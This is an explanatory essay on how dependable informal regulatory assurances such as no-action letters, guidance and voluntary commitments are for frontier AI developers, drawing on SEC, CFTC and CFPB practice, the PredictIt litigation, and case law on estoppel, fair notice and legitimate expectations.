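# How reliable are informal regulatory assurances for developers of advanced AI?

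## What is an informal regulatory assurance, and how can it fail?

An informal regulatory assurance is a statement by a public body that leads a company to expect no penalty for specified conduct, but that is not a binding rule or contract. Financial, drug and telecoms regulators have given such assurances for decades, largely because companies want answers faster than anyone can write rules. Governments now make similar statements to developers of advanced AI, often hoping the companies will share what they learn about the dangers of their systems.

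Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) finds in testing that an unreleased model gives real help with making a biological weapon when a user phrases the request in a certain way. No law requires the company to tell anyone, but a government agency has said that it wants to hear about such flaws and will not punish companies that report them. If the company reports the flaw, the agency can help it check the fix and can warn other developers whose models may share the flaw. But the report is also a written record of what the company knew and when, and the official who reads it three years later may not be the one who made the promise.

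### The forms an assurance takes

Officials use many names for informal assurances, but a company mostly needs to know who is giving the assurance, whom it binds and whether it covers one company or all of them.

| Form | Who speaks | Whom it binds | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter: an agency or its staff will not take or recommend enforcement action over conduct the recipient has described | Usually staff, sometimes the agency | At most the office or agency that issued it | The recipient, sometimes others in the same position |
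| Guidance: a published account of how an agency reads the law or means to use its powers | The agency | Nobody, in the way a rule would | Everyone in the field |
| Enforcement discretion: an agency's freedom not to pursue a violation | The agency, sometimes by silence | Nobody; the agency can start enforcing again | One company or many |
| Waiver: relief from the requirement itself | The agency, or staff with delegated power | The agency | Usually a named company |
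| Safe harbor: protection from liability or penalties for those who meet stated conditions | A legislature or an agency | Depends on whether it rests on a statute, a rule or mere policy | Anyone who meets the conditions |
| Voluntary commitment: a pledge to a government that no law obliges a company to make or keep | The company | Nobody, in law | The companies that sign |

The no-action letter is the best-documented form of informal assurance. *Staff No-Action Letter Highlights Renewed Focus On SEC Regulation A* (2025), in Today's General Counsel, describes a typical one. In June 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, told the company BirchBioMed that they would not recommend enforcement if it filed to end its reporting duties without meeting one technical requirement. BirchBioMed had already returned all its investors' money.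 *No Action Letters*, a short SEC explainer for investors, gives the general terms. The assurance depends on the facts in the request, staff may sometimes let others with substantially similar facts rely on it, and staff reserve the right to change their position.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, sets out the distinctions in a rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*. A CFTC no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, not the commissioners or staff elsewhere in the agency, and only the named beneficiary may rely on it. An interpretative letter also binds only the issuing division, but people other than the beneficiary may rely on it. An exemptive letter, which is effectively a waiver, binds the whole commission. Staff can grant one only where the commission has the power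 to exempt and has delegated that power to them.

Unlike a waiver, which removes an obligation, a no-action letter leaves the obligation in place, and one office promises not to enforce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) explains that declining to enforce a provision against one company does not change the provision, and that the agency can still enforce it against other companies.

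In practice staff letters carry more weight than these terms suggest. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, treats no-action letters as a kind of prosecutorial discretion which does not bind agency heads but which agencies usually honor. The habit is old. Lockhart, in *SEC No-Action Letters*, a study from 1972, found that the SEC treated its staff's letters as binding although no court had settled whether it had to. Its enforcement staff would still investigate a share sale until they were satisfied that the sale matched the facts in the letter. (Whether courts protect a company that relied on an assurance is a separate matter, and the answer is less comforting.)

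The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes in its 2024 recommendations, *Individualized Guidance*, that agencies' advice to individual requesters ranges from a signed letter to the body of an email. It also notes that some of this advice gives the requester a defense if the agency later brings a case.

Guidance is formally weaker but applies far more widely. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the FDA, though employees who want to depart from it need a justification and a supervisor's agreement. This requirement protects a company from a reviewer who would depart from the guidance alone, but not from a new commissioner who wants a new policy.

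"Safe harbor" is the label most likely to mislead, because it covers both the strongest protection in the table and some of the weakest. A safe harbor in a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it. The 1996 "safety zone" for certain small hospital mergers was about as durable as any other guidance, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department published it in a statement of enforcement policy. An AI company offered a safe harbor should ask what document it comes from.

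In a voluntary commitment, the company makes the promise instead of the government, for example to test its models or to share the results with officials before release. The government often doesn't say what it will do in return, as in several of the agreements between governments and AI developers. The company may infer, perhaps correctly, that cooperating will earn it lighter rules or more sympathetic treatment when something goes wrong. But no official has said so, and the company has no written assurance to cite if that treatment never comes.

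The established procedures would also serve the developer with the flawed model poorly. Barring extraordinary circumstances, CFTC staff issue letters only about proposed conduct, not about something already done. They do not answer hypothetical questions or requests on behalf of unnamed clients. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division* warns that if a request describes ongoing conduct that raises competition concerns, the agency will refuse to give an opinion and may open an investigation instead. Under similar rules, the developer could ask whether reporting the flaw would itself bring a penalty, because it has not yet reported it, but it would be unlikely to get an assurance about the training run that produced the flaw.

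### How an assurance fails

A reversal is any event that ends or weakens an assurance. Two kinds of reversal, withdrawal and breach of conditions, can be hard to tell apart, as happened with PredictIt, a platform where people trade on election results and other political events. In 2014 CFTC staff issued a no-action letter for the platform with nine conditions, including that PredictIt stay small and non-profit, serve academic research, cap the number of traders in a contract at 5,000 and have university faculty in charge. Eight years later the CFTC withdrew the letter, citing failure to comply, and ordered PredictIt to liquidate every open position. According to *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, the division responsible did not say which condition PredictIt had broken, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breach drove the decision or the agency had simply changed its mind. Having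 many conditions in a letter makes it easier for an agency that has changed its mind to find a breach to cite.

In 2019 the CFPB tried to make its no-action letters firmer. Under its 2016 policy, a letter was only a staff recommendation, and staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason. In the 2019 policy, the Bureau dropped that wording, had an authorized official sign for the Bureau itself, and told recipients they could reasonably rely on its commitments. The Bureau said it wanted to spare applicants the "whiplash" of one set of staff undoing another's work. It also worried that the old wording had put companies off applying. It had issued only one letter in nearly three years, but that is weak evidence for the worry, because the Bureau had designed the 2016 policy to yield no more than three letters a year and had asked for a great deal of paperwork. The 2019 policy was also a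 non-binding statement that the Bureau remained free to change.

Even these firmer letters carried conditions. One that matters a good deal for AI required the recipient to tell the Bureau about material changes to its product and any sign that the product was not performing as anticipated. If the recipient reported such a sign, the Bureau could terminate the letter. If it did not report it and customers suffered serious harm, the Bureau could also pursue it for past conduct. A trade association pointed out that products built on machine learning keep changing after launch, so the facts in the application become outdated. The Bureau responded with a procedure for modifying letters, which it expected to take about 30 days per request. A company that updates its model every few weeks would spend much of its time with a product that no longer matched the description its letter covered.

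Informal assurances can also expire or be narrowed, though these failures get less attention. The SEC's Division of Investment Management (2025) keeps a running list of staff statements that it has modified or withdrawn, which includes examples of both. In June 2016, staff gave the fund manager Fidelity a letter about loans and auditor independence, which expired in December 2017. They issued a second letter in September 2017 and withdrew it in October 2019, after the commission had addressed the question in a formal release. Staff narrowed the 1971 Alphadex letter by withdrawing only what it said about advertising.

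By far the largest group on the list was withdrawn because a rule replaced it. The SEC adopted a new rule on marketing by investment advisers in December 2020. In October 2021 its staff announced which older letters would be withdrawn, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Update Regarding Withdrawal and Modification of Staff Letters*, and on 4 November 2022 about sixty were, some over half a century old. These withdrawals were routine. Advisers had known for almost two years that new requirements were coming, and a binding rule now covered what the letters had covered informally. Some advisers may have preferred the old answers, but PredictIt lost its permission to operate and got no rule in exchange.

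The last way an assurance can fail is that someone it never bound takes action, even though whoever gave it has not changed their mind. This can happen within one agency, since the CFTC's commissioners may bring a case that a division promised not to recommend. It can happen between governments. After Wyoming's banking regulator issued a no-action letter on the custody of digital assets, the SEC's staff issued their own statement about it in November 2020, which they withdrew in May 2025. It can also happen in a private lawsuit. Trade associations asked the CFPB to affirm in its letters that the product was lawful, so that courts, other regulators and private litigants would defer. The Bureau refused, saying that its letters would express no legal conclusion and that companies wanting stronger protection from liability should use a separate program. The developer in the opening example faces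 the same risk, because a federal agency's promise not to punish it does not bind a state attorney general or the family of someone the model helped to hurt.

### Prospective and retroactive reversals

The harm a reversal does to a company depends heavily on whether it is prospective, affecting only what the company does afterwards, or retroactive, exposing the company to enforcement for what it did while the assurance stood.

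The FTC's rules, as carried by the legal database Lexaris, treat advice from the commission differently from advice from its staff. If the commission rescinds its own advice, it will not proceed against a requester who relied on it in good faith, gave complete and accurate facts, and stopped promptly once told of the rescission. If staff gave the advice, the commission keeps the right to rescind it and, where appropriate, to bring an enforcement case. The FTC's staff counted more than 100 opinions on health care since 1982, of which the commission had issued nine. Most of these opinions therefore came from staff and left companies' past conduct open to enforcement.

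The CFPB's 2019 letters came close to the safer model. Once a letter was terminated, the Bureau would not pursue past conduct unless a failure to comply in good faith had caused substantial injury, and it intended to allow six months to wind down the product. Similarly, ACUS urges agencies generally to reduce or waive penalties for people who followed their advice, or to enforce only against later conduct, even where those people had no right to rely on the advice.

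A prospective reversal can still do serious harm, as PredictIt found, but most businesses can bear the risk because they can stop the activity. A company that has told an agency about a dangerous flaw cannot take the disclosure back. If the assurance lapses next year, the agency still has the report and can use it to decide what to inspect or which release to oppose. That use is not formally retroactive, but the company would still be worse off for having disclosed. A promise to change course only going forward is therefore worth less to a company deciding whether to disclose than to a fund manager deciding how to advertise.

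### Why the count needs a denominator

Lists of reversals are easy to compile, but a company can learn very little from them because nobody keeps a list of the assurances that held. The useful figure is the reversal rate, which is the number of reversals divided by the number of assurances in force.

In 2019 the CFPB used the agencies' websites to count over 2,500 SEC no-action letters since 1971 and over 1,500 CFTC letters since 1975. Less than 1% of either group appeared to have been terminated, withdrawn or revoked. That low rate is reassuring, but it rests on an incomplete count. Lockhart reports that in 1968 a single SEC division was producing about 5,000 letters a year, including refusals. At that pace, half a year's output would equal the Bureau's SEC total for five decades. Part of the difference reflects a real decline, because a rule adopted in 1972 removed much of the need for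 letters. Part of it reflects gaps in the online record. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management Staff No-Action and Interpretive Letters* page begins in 1993, and some earlier letters were never posted.

The numerator has holes as well. The SEC division warns that its list of withdrawn statements is not exhaustive. The sixty or so advertising letters that went in November 2022 would by themselves come to more than 2% of the Bureau's 2,500, so one day of tidying up could more than double the apparent rate without making any adviser's position less secure. (More than half of those letters date from before 1990, so many may not have been in the 2,500 to begin with.)

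Some letters are also at risk only briefly. About four-fifths of the letters from the office that Lockhart studied told a shareholder whether he could sell a particular block of unregistered stock. Once he had sold it, only a retroactive withdrawal could affect him. Counting those letters alongside one like PredictIt's, on which an entire business depended for eight years, makes assurances look safer than they are for anyone with a continuing activity to protect. A better measure would count withdrawals per year in force. If 100 letters were in force for a combined 1,000 years and five were withdrawn, the risk would be half a percent a year. A developer could multiply that rate by the number of years it expects to need protection. It would also want to exclude tidying-up withdrawals and count retroactive reversals separately.

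For voluntary commitments no such sum is possible, since nobody can count the assurances that companies inferred and officials never put into words.

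## What can a company do in law when an assurance is withdrawn?

When an agency withdraws an assurance, the company needs to know whether it can continue what it was doing and, separately, whether the agency can punish it for having done it. The natural argument in both cases is that the government told the company it would be fine, but American courts almost always reject that argument.

### Why courts rarely hold the government to its staff's word

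Under a doctrine called estoppel, if one private party makes a definite statement, and another reasonably relies on it and ends up worse off, a court can stop the first from going back on it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) is the standard example of how hard it is to use estoppel against the government. A nonprofit home-care provider had asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare claims on the government's behalf, whether it could claim for salaries that another federal grant already covered. A manager at Travelers said it could, and the provider got the same answer several more times, always orally. It made about 4,000 home visits in 1974 and over 81,000 in the next three years. Then the health department decided that the advice was wrong, and Travelers demanded $71,480 back. The Court sided with the government because the provider had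 lost only money it should never have received, and should have known that a claims manager did not make policy.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule out estoppel against the government in every case, because citizens have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from officials. Six years later, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), it closed off a large class of claims by holding that judges cannot order a payment from the Treasury that Congress has not authorized, whatever an official told the claimant. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, had asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn as a school-bus driver without losing his disability pension. He relied on the out-of-date form the specialist gave him, earned too much, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court added that it had reversed every finding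 of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 209 Estoppel* makes the same point.

In both cases the claimant wanted public money, whereas a company fined for something agency staff approved in writing would be using estoppel as a defense. The rule about the Treasury would not apply, and the company would be losing more than money it was never entitled to. It could therefore still argue estoppel, but it would be relying on an argument that has never won at the Supreme Court. A typical no-action letter would also give it weak support, because reliance has to be reasonable and staff write disclaimers so that it won't be. Criminal charges are a partial exception. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court let a company charged with discharging waste into a river argue that the Army Corps of Engineers'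 regulations had misled it.

Agencies can also change published guidance quickly. In 2006 the Labor Department told mortgage lenders that their loan officers were generally not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it told them the opposite. It did not ask for public comment either time. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed this, holding that an agency that can issue an interpretation without public comment can replace it the same way. The Court acknowledged, in a passage that *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* quotes, that agencies may sometimes issue interpretations instead of formal rules mainly to avoid public comment.

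### Fair notice and the duty to explain

Fair notice protects a company for what it did before the agency changed its position. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), drug company sales representatives sued for overtime. The Labor Department backed them in court briefs, although for decades it had taken no action against the industry, which employed about 90,000 sales representatives. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the department's new interpretation because doing so would have imposed massive liability for conduct that came before it was announced. *Christopher* concerns how much weight judges give an agency's interpretation, while the rule that cancels penalties comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. A federal appeals court in Washington applied that rule in 1995, when it threw out a $25,000 fine on General Electric because the Environmental Protection Agency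 had not made its reading of a disposal rule clear in advance. The Supreme Court applied it to broadcasters in *FCC v. Fox* (2012).

The fair notice defense can work well for a company that followed published guidance. It usually doesn't work for a company with a no-action letter, because the company asked for the letter knowing that its plans might break a rule. The university behind PredictIt, for example, named the registration requirements in its request for relief, so it could hardly claim later that it hadn't known about them. The defense also doesn't cover conduct after the agency announces its new view.

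For conduct after the withdrawal, the company has to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies act. Courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", and an agency that changes its position has to show that it is aware of the change, give good reasons for it, and consider serious reliance on the old position. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department rule that car dealers must pay overtime to employees who sell repairs, because the department had barely explained why it abandoned the opposite view, which it had held since 1978.

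*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) is more useful to holders of informal assurances. It concerned DACA, a program begun in 2012 under which the government deferred the deportation of people brought to the country as children. The officials who created it had said that it conferred no rights and that each grant lasted two years. When a new administration ended the program, the government argued that nobody could have relied on it given those disclaimers. The Court held that disclaimers affect how strong the reliance was, but that the agency had to weigh that reliance itself and had not done so. Nearly every no-action letter includes similar disclaimers, so if they had been enough to settle the question, recipients would have had no argument based on reliance.

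*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows the limits of a legal challenge. Makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids applied to the FDA for permission to sell them after the agency's guidance indicated that long-term clinical studies might not be necessary. The FDA refused because they lacked strong evidence that flavored products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements after the applicants had prepared to meet them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the refusals were consistent enough with the guidance, in which the FDA had never committed itself to accepting weaker evidence. It sent back only a narrower question about the FDA's failure to read marketing plans that it had earlier called critical.

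A court has to find that an agency changed its position before it can ask whether the agency justified the change. The more carefully officials hedge their guidance, the harder it is for a company to prove a change. Even if the company proves that the agency changed its position and explained the change badly, it wins only a reconsideration, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons.

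### PredictIt in court

The best test of these doctrines on a no-action letter is the litigation over PredictIt, the political prediction market. The CFTC (2014) modeled PredictIt's letter on one that its staff gave the University of Iowa in 1993 for a small election market. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked for looser limits: 5,000 traders per contract, anyone allowed to trade on politics, some advertising, and $850 per trader instead of Iowa's $500, about the same after inflation. Staff agreed, but warned that any changed facts could void the relief and that they could end it at their discretion. The letter mentioned Aristotle, a for-profit company, only as the contractor that would check users' identities.

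By 2022 staff had concluded that Aristotle was running the market. According to the CFTC (2023), they met the university's representatives that June and gave this and two other reasons for ending the relief: a university subsidiary was taking money from Aristotle, and PredictIt listed contracts that the letter did not cover. The CFTC (2022) included none of these reasons in its formal withdrawal that August, which set 15 February 2023 as the date for closing all remaining contracts.

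Traders, academics who used the market's data, and the market's operators sued, but the university did not. The district court in Texas went about three months without ruling on their request for an injunction. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit treated that delay as a refusal, and on 26 January, twenty days before the scheduled shutdown, it ordered the CFTC to let trading continue.

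In March, a few weeks after the oral argument, staff replaced the withdrawal with a letter in which they found, "as a preliminary matter", that the 2014 relief was void, and this time they gave reasons. The platform was taking 10% of traders' profits and 5% of withdrawals, which looked like more than a small nonprofit would need. It had also listed contracts on the number of Ebola cases in the United States, the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and the extradition of a lion poacher, whereas the 2014 letter described contracts on national elections, party nominees and interest rates. Some of these look like real breaches. But by the CFTC's own account, the platform had begun listing out-of-scope contracts in 2014, soon after the letter, and staff had dealt with it about them repeatedly without ending the relief.

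A court can review only a "final agency action", so the majority had to show that a staff letter fell into that category. It reasoned that the APA counts any "form of permission" as a license, and that the university had requested the letter to get approval before spending heavily. The majority considered the withdrawal final because it could not be appealed within the agency. It found that the withdrawal had legal consequences because, under a CFTC regulation, the recipient of a letter "may rely" on it.

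The rest was easier. Staff had given no reasons in August, and had not explained why they rejected milder options. The court refused to accept reasons produced after oral argument, in a letter that it held to violate its own injunction. It also found fault with the March letter on its merits. Under the APA, the holder of a license must normally get a chance to show or achieve compliance before losing it, and staff had only invited objections, with eighteen days to send them. (The statute makes exceptions for willful violations and where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency that wanted to pull an assurance from an AI developer over a dangerous model would surely invoke them.)

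The judges' reasoning on harm matters most to a company deciding how much to spend in reliance on a letter. Federal agencies are generally immune from claims for damages, so a company cannot recover the cost of complying with an unlawful withdrawal. That left an injunction as the only useful remedy.

Judge Ho, who supplied the second vote, conceded that the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with decisions from other circuits and that, as far as he knew, no circuit had accepted it before. He still thought the question close enough to justify a temporary order. Judge Graves dissented, writing that a staff promise not to recommend prosecution did not determine anyone's rights and was not permission in any ordinary sense. The majority also cited its circuit's 2021 ruling in the e-cigarette litigation. The Supreme Court later rejected the circuit's approach in that litigation, but *Encino* and *Regents*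 support the same point about reliance.

The case then went to Washington, where a judge returned it to Texas in May 2024 and said it should never have come to her court, according to Law360's *Clarke et al v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*. In January 2025 the plaintiffs complained, in *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025), that the CFTC seemed committed to getting out of the lawsuit and then trying again. They also alleged that the stated violations were a pretext, and that the real problem was other institutions citing PredictIt when they asked to offer political contracts themselves.

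The PredictIt case ended by agreement in July 2025, under a new acting chair of the CFTC. In an amended letter, CFTC staff let a nonprofit run by a board of American academics take over the market, and allowed Aristotle to handle day-to-day operations and the academics to be paid. They dropped the cap on traders and raised the investment limit to $3,500, as Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025) reported. They also defined political events broadly enough to include court decisions and the departures of officials. The letter thus allowed much of what staff had called violations in 2023. According to PredictIt (2025), the court then entered a final judgment that declared the earlier withdrawal invalid and barred the CFTC from closing the market over its current structure. In September the agency also gave Aristotle full exchange and clearinghouse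 licenses, which it had been waiting for since late 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025).

PredictIt's lawyer thanked both the courts and the agency's new leadership. The change of leadership probably mattered at least as much as the courts, and the injunction mainly kept the market open until then. Because the parties settled, the courts have only provisionally answered whether withdrawing a no-action letter is final agency action.

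### Should courts review these letters at all?

*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* argues that the Fifth Circuit got this wrong. Courts do not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because choosing targets is the agency's job, and a no-action letter announces such a decision in advance. On this view, withdrawing the letter returns the company to the same position as everyone else, exposed to possible enforcement, and the company can defend itself if enforcement comes.

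The majority replied that the plaintiffs were challenging the removal of a document on which the agency's own rules let the recipient rely, not asking the court to order or forbid a prosecution. That reply is mostly persuasive on the facts of *Clarke*, because the CFTC did more than recover its freedom to prosecute. Its lawyers told the court that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated" without the letter, but its staff had told the university to liquidate the market by 11:59 p.m. on a particular date.

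The conflict with other circuits is also narrower than Judge Ho's concession suggests, because nobody in the Seventh or Third Circuit case had lost a letter. In the Seventh Circuit, the Chicago Board of Trade was challenging a letter that SEC staff had given to someone else, and in the Third, a shareholder was suing Wal-Mart. Still, both courts described these letters as informal staff views that decide nothing, and a company that loses a letter in either circuit would have to argue that this language doesn't control its case. *Clarke* itself may not reach far beyond the CFTC. In *Fifth Circuit Breaks From No-Action Pack*, the law firm Carlton Fields says the reasoning would seem to cover SEC letters too. That is right about the "form of permission" argument but more doubtful about the "may rely" argument, which depended on the wording of a CFTC regulation.

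Connor Raso, a lawyer at a US audit regulator, argues in Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* that companies will be the main losers if courts police withdrawals. He expects agencies to end their no-action programs, delete the rules that let recipients rely on letters, or write shorter letters with more disclaimers. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Richmond*, that officials would stop giving advice if their mistakes could bind the Treasury. The worry is reasonable, but Raso exaggerates the burden when he writes that only the whole agency could now rescind a letter, through steps such as public comment or a hearing. The judges asked the agency to give reasons, give some thought to alternatives, and offer a chance to fix the breach. Staff had most of the reasons ready in June 2022 but left them out of the letter.

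Defenders of the decision argue that companies risk enforcement if they ignore guidance, but if they follow it, the agency can still change its mind because it was never bound (Lee 2025, *An Inch or a Mile*). Judicial review at least makes the agency explain why it changed its mind.

### Firmer ground: contracts and statutes

A company's main way to recover money is to sue for breach of contract. When savings banks were failing in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthier ones to take them over by promising favorable accounting. The buyers could count the shortfall they took on toward their required capital, as an intangible asset called supervisory goodwill, and write it off over decades. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice, which left many buyers suddenly short of capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach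 of contract. The leading opinion reasoned that regulators had agreed that the government would bear the cost if the law changed, not that the law would stay the same.

That arrangement is attractive because it leaves the government free to change policy and spares the company the loss, but it was slow. Regulators had already seized two of the three banks in the case, and the third, Glendale, won its final award of about $380 million in 2004, fifteen years after the statute. A contract also needs something given in exchange and an official with authority to make it. An agent without authority cannot bind the United States, a rule that goes back to 1813, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Richmond*. Staff who write no-action letters usually disclaim any power to commit their agency.

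Legislatures can also protect reliance directly. Under a 1947 statute, an employer has a complete defense to an overtime claim if it followed, in good faith, a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's wage division, even if the department later rescinds that interpretation or a court finds it wrong. The Supreme Court pointed to this defense in *Perez*. The mortgage lenders could not stop the department from withdrawing its 2006 letter, but those who had relied on the letter had a defense for the years it was in effect. Unlike a promise of enforcement discretion, this defense also works against private lawsuits.

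A company's statutory protection for relying on an assurance depends on which documents the statute covers. The Truth in Lending Act, which governs consumer credit, protects good-faith reliance on formal rules and on interpretations by authorized agency employees. The federal securities laws protect reliance on a "rule, regulation, or order" of the SEC, but not on the staff letters that the industry uses every day.

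### Legitimate expectations in Britain and the EU

British and European courts are more favourable than American ones to people who relied on an official assurance. In *Coughlan* (1999), an English health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients that a new facility would be their home for life, and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal stopped the closure. It held that where a public body has created a legitimate expectation of a real benefit, the court itself decides whether an overriding public interest justifies breaking the promise. An American judge would normally ask only whether the authority had explained its decision.

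The doctrine has strict conditions, though. The court in *Coughlan* thought it would mostly help one person or a few people who had been given a promise that resembled a contract, so it suits the recipient of an individual letter better than an industry reading guidance. In an earlier tax case, English judges required that the official's statement be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and that the taxpayer had disclosed everything relevant to that official. PredictIt's letter would very likely have failed that test because staff could end it at their discretion. English courts also do not normally award damages for a disappointed expectation.

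EU courts sometimes protect companies that relied on an official assurance. The European Community paid dairy farmers to stop selling milk for five years, then in the 1980s denied them milk quotas because it based quotas on output in a year when they had sold none. The Court of Justice struck down this exclusion in *Mulder* (1988) and in 1992 held the Community liable for some of the farmers' losses. A claimant still needs precise and unconditional assurances from an authorized source, and cannot complain of a change that a prudent business would have foreseen.

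### What each remedy is worth

A company can rarely stop a withdrawal outright. An English court can block one if the regulator made a clear promise to a few people. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a final judgment like PredictIt's, and by then the CFTC no longer wanted to close the market. A company can recover money under a contract and, in Europe, occasionally on the basis of legitimate expectations. A suit under the APA mostly delays the withdrawal, but delay can help a lot when agency heads change every few years. PredictIt needed a delay of two and a half years.

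Fair notice and the statutory defenses let the withdrawal stand but remove the penalty for what the company did before it. The developer that reported a dangerous flaw in its model needs this protection rather than an injunction, because it has no continuing activity for an injunction to preserve. Fair notice would help only if the law had been unclear about the conduct in the report. For more reliable protection, the developer would need a statute that covers the kind of assurance it received.

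## How often have financial regulators gone back on assurances?

Courts seldom restore an assurance that an agency has ended, so a company depends mostly on the agency's willingness to keep it. Financial regulators provide the best evidence of how often agencies end assurances because they have issued thousands of assurance letters and published many of them. SEC staff have rarely withdrawn an assurance without a rule to replace it. CFTC staff have often given temporary assurances and then renewed them. The CFPB has issued few letters and has repeatedly changed its mind about whether to issue them.

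### How companies get and use an SEC letter

According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of and Compliance With Conditions and Representations Related to Exemptive Orders* (2011), a company sends its request to the division that regulates its business. The company describes its plans, analyzes the facts and the law, and promises safeguards such as extra disclosures. A staff attorney reviews the request. If the staff agree, they send a letter that covers only the facts described.

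In 2008 the fund manager TCW asked whether its advisers could send clients marketing material that named individual investments. It proposed to show at least five of the holdings that had helped performance most and an equal number of those that had hurt it most, so that it could not advertise only its successes. Staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management agreed in a letter, which they withdrew fourteen years later when a new rule covered the subject.

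Other firms could read TCW's letter and design their own material to match, because the SEC has published its staff's letters since 1970. Before that it kept them private so that people could get advice without exposing their business plans. When it asked for comments on publishing them in 1968, it suggested that publicity might make applicants more candid and discourage unnecessary requests. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management Submission Form for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* now lets a company that does not want to be named give its lawyer's name instead, which CFTC staff would not accept.

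An internal SEC memo from 1977 explains why companies trust no-action letters even though they bind few people. An exemption gives more protection than a letter because in practice it also stops private suits, but the memo described it as very unlikely that the commission would bring a case after its staff had declined to.

### What ended 336 staff statements

By May 2025 the division's list of modified or withdrawn statements had 336 entries, two of them duplicates. Staff withdrew or narrowed 264 of these in 2022, including 207 on 4 November. The other entries comprise five from 2017 to 2019, 25 from 2020, 38 from 2021, two from 2023 and two from 2025.

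On one day that November, staff withdrew about sixty letters on advertising and 137 on paying people to find clients, all of which the same rule replaced. Most of the 137 had let advisers pay banks and brokers for referrals even though courts or regulators had sanctioned those firms. Staff wrote ten of them on one day in October 2003, to ten investment banks.

| What ended the statements | Entries | Time between announcement and withdrawal |
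|---|---|---|
| Rule on advertising and paid referrals | 204 | Almost two years |
| Rule on share offerings by closed-end funds | 38 | Almost 16 months |
| Rule on funds' use of derivatives | 37 | 21 months |
| Rule on variable annuity documents | 22 | Under four months for 20, almost 22 months for two |
| Rule on funds that invest in other funds | 12 | About 15 months |
| Rule on valuing investments | 6 | 21 months |
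| Rule on exchange-traded funds | 4 | About 15 months |
| Rule on auditor independence | 2 | Under four months (one letter had already expired) |
| Commission interpretation of advisers' duties | 1 | Five weeks |
| End of temporary relief | 5 | Temporary from the start |
| Change of staff view, with no new rule | 5 | None |

About 97% of the entries on the SEC's list follow from a commission rule. Some of these rules turned the staff's answer into law. Between 2010 and March 2020, for example, staff gave 36 letters to closed-end funds about the same filing requirement. The commission adopted a rule five weeks after the last letter, so later funds did not need one. Other rules were stricter than the letters they replaced. Staff had let funds use derivatives if they set assets aside to cover them, but a 2020 rule added limits on a fund's overall risk. Funds that used derivatives heavily were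 probably worse off, but the list does not show how many were affected.

Companies usually had more than a year to adjust to a new rule. When staff changed their own view, they announced the change and withdrew the old statement on the same day.

### Who was worse off

Only two of the five changes of view took an assurance away. The two crypto statements, which staff withdrew in May 2025, were cautions rather than assurances, so withdrawing them benefited the industry. One was about a Wyoming regulator's letter and the other about funds that invest in bitcoin futures.

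The 2020 change on takeover defenses also helped the funds concerned. Federal law requires a fund's shares to carry equal voting rights, while some state laws let a company take votes away from anyone who buys more than a set percentage of its shares, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *No-Action Letter* page. In a 2010 letter, staff told a fund called Boulder that using such a state law would conflict with the federal one. In 2020 they withdrew the letter and said they would not recommend enforcement against funds that used such laws. The change hurt investors who buy large stakes to force changes at a fund. The staff's new view did not bind those investors, and in 2023 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for one of them against funds that had adopted similar restrictions.

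The remaining two are letters that staff sent in 2004 to Egan-Jones and Institutional Shareholder Services. Both are proxy advisers, firms that tell fund managers how to vote their clients' shares. A manager can have a conflict of interest in voting, for example if it also wants to run the company's pension plan. The letters indicated that a manager could deal with such a conflict by following an independent adviser's recommendations, and that an adviser could count as independent even if it also sold services to the companies it assessed. Critics thought this encouraged managers to follow the advisers without thinking. Staff withdrew both letters on 13 September 2018, and the commission did not issue its own guidance on the subject until August 2019, so managers had no replacement for the letters for about eleven months. This was a reversal, but a mild one, since managers could still hire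 proxy advisers and nobody had to close a business.

The letters that expired probably did more harm. A European law that took effect in January 2018, MiFID II, led many investment managers to pay for research separately instead of through trading commissions. An American broker that accepted such payments risked having to register as an investment adviser. In October 2017, SEC staff gave the brokers' trade association a temporary letter that removed this risk. They renewed it in 2019 and let it lapse on 3 July 2023, with no rule to replace it. The brokers knew the date in advance, but some lost a permission they had used for about five and a half years.

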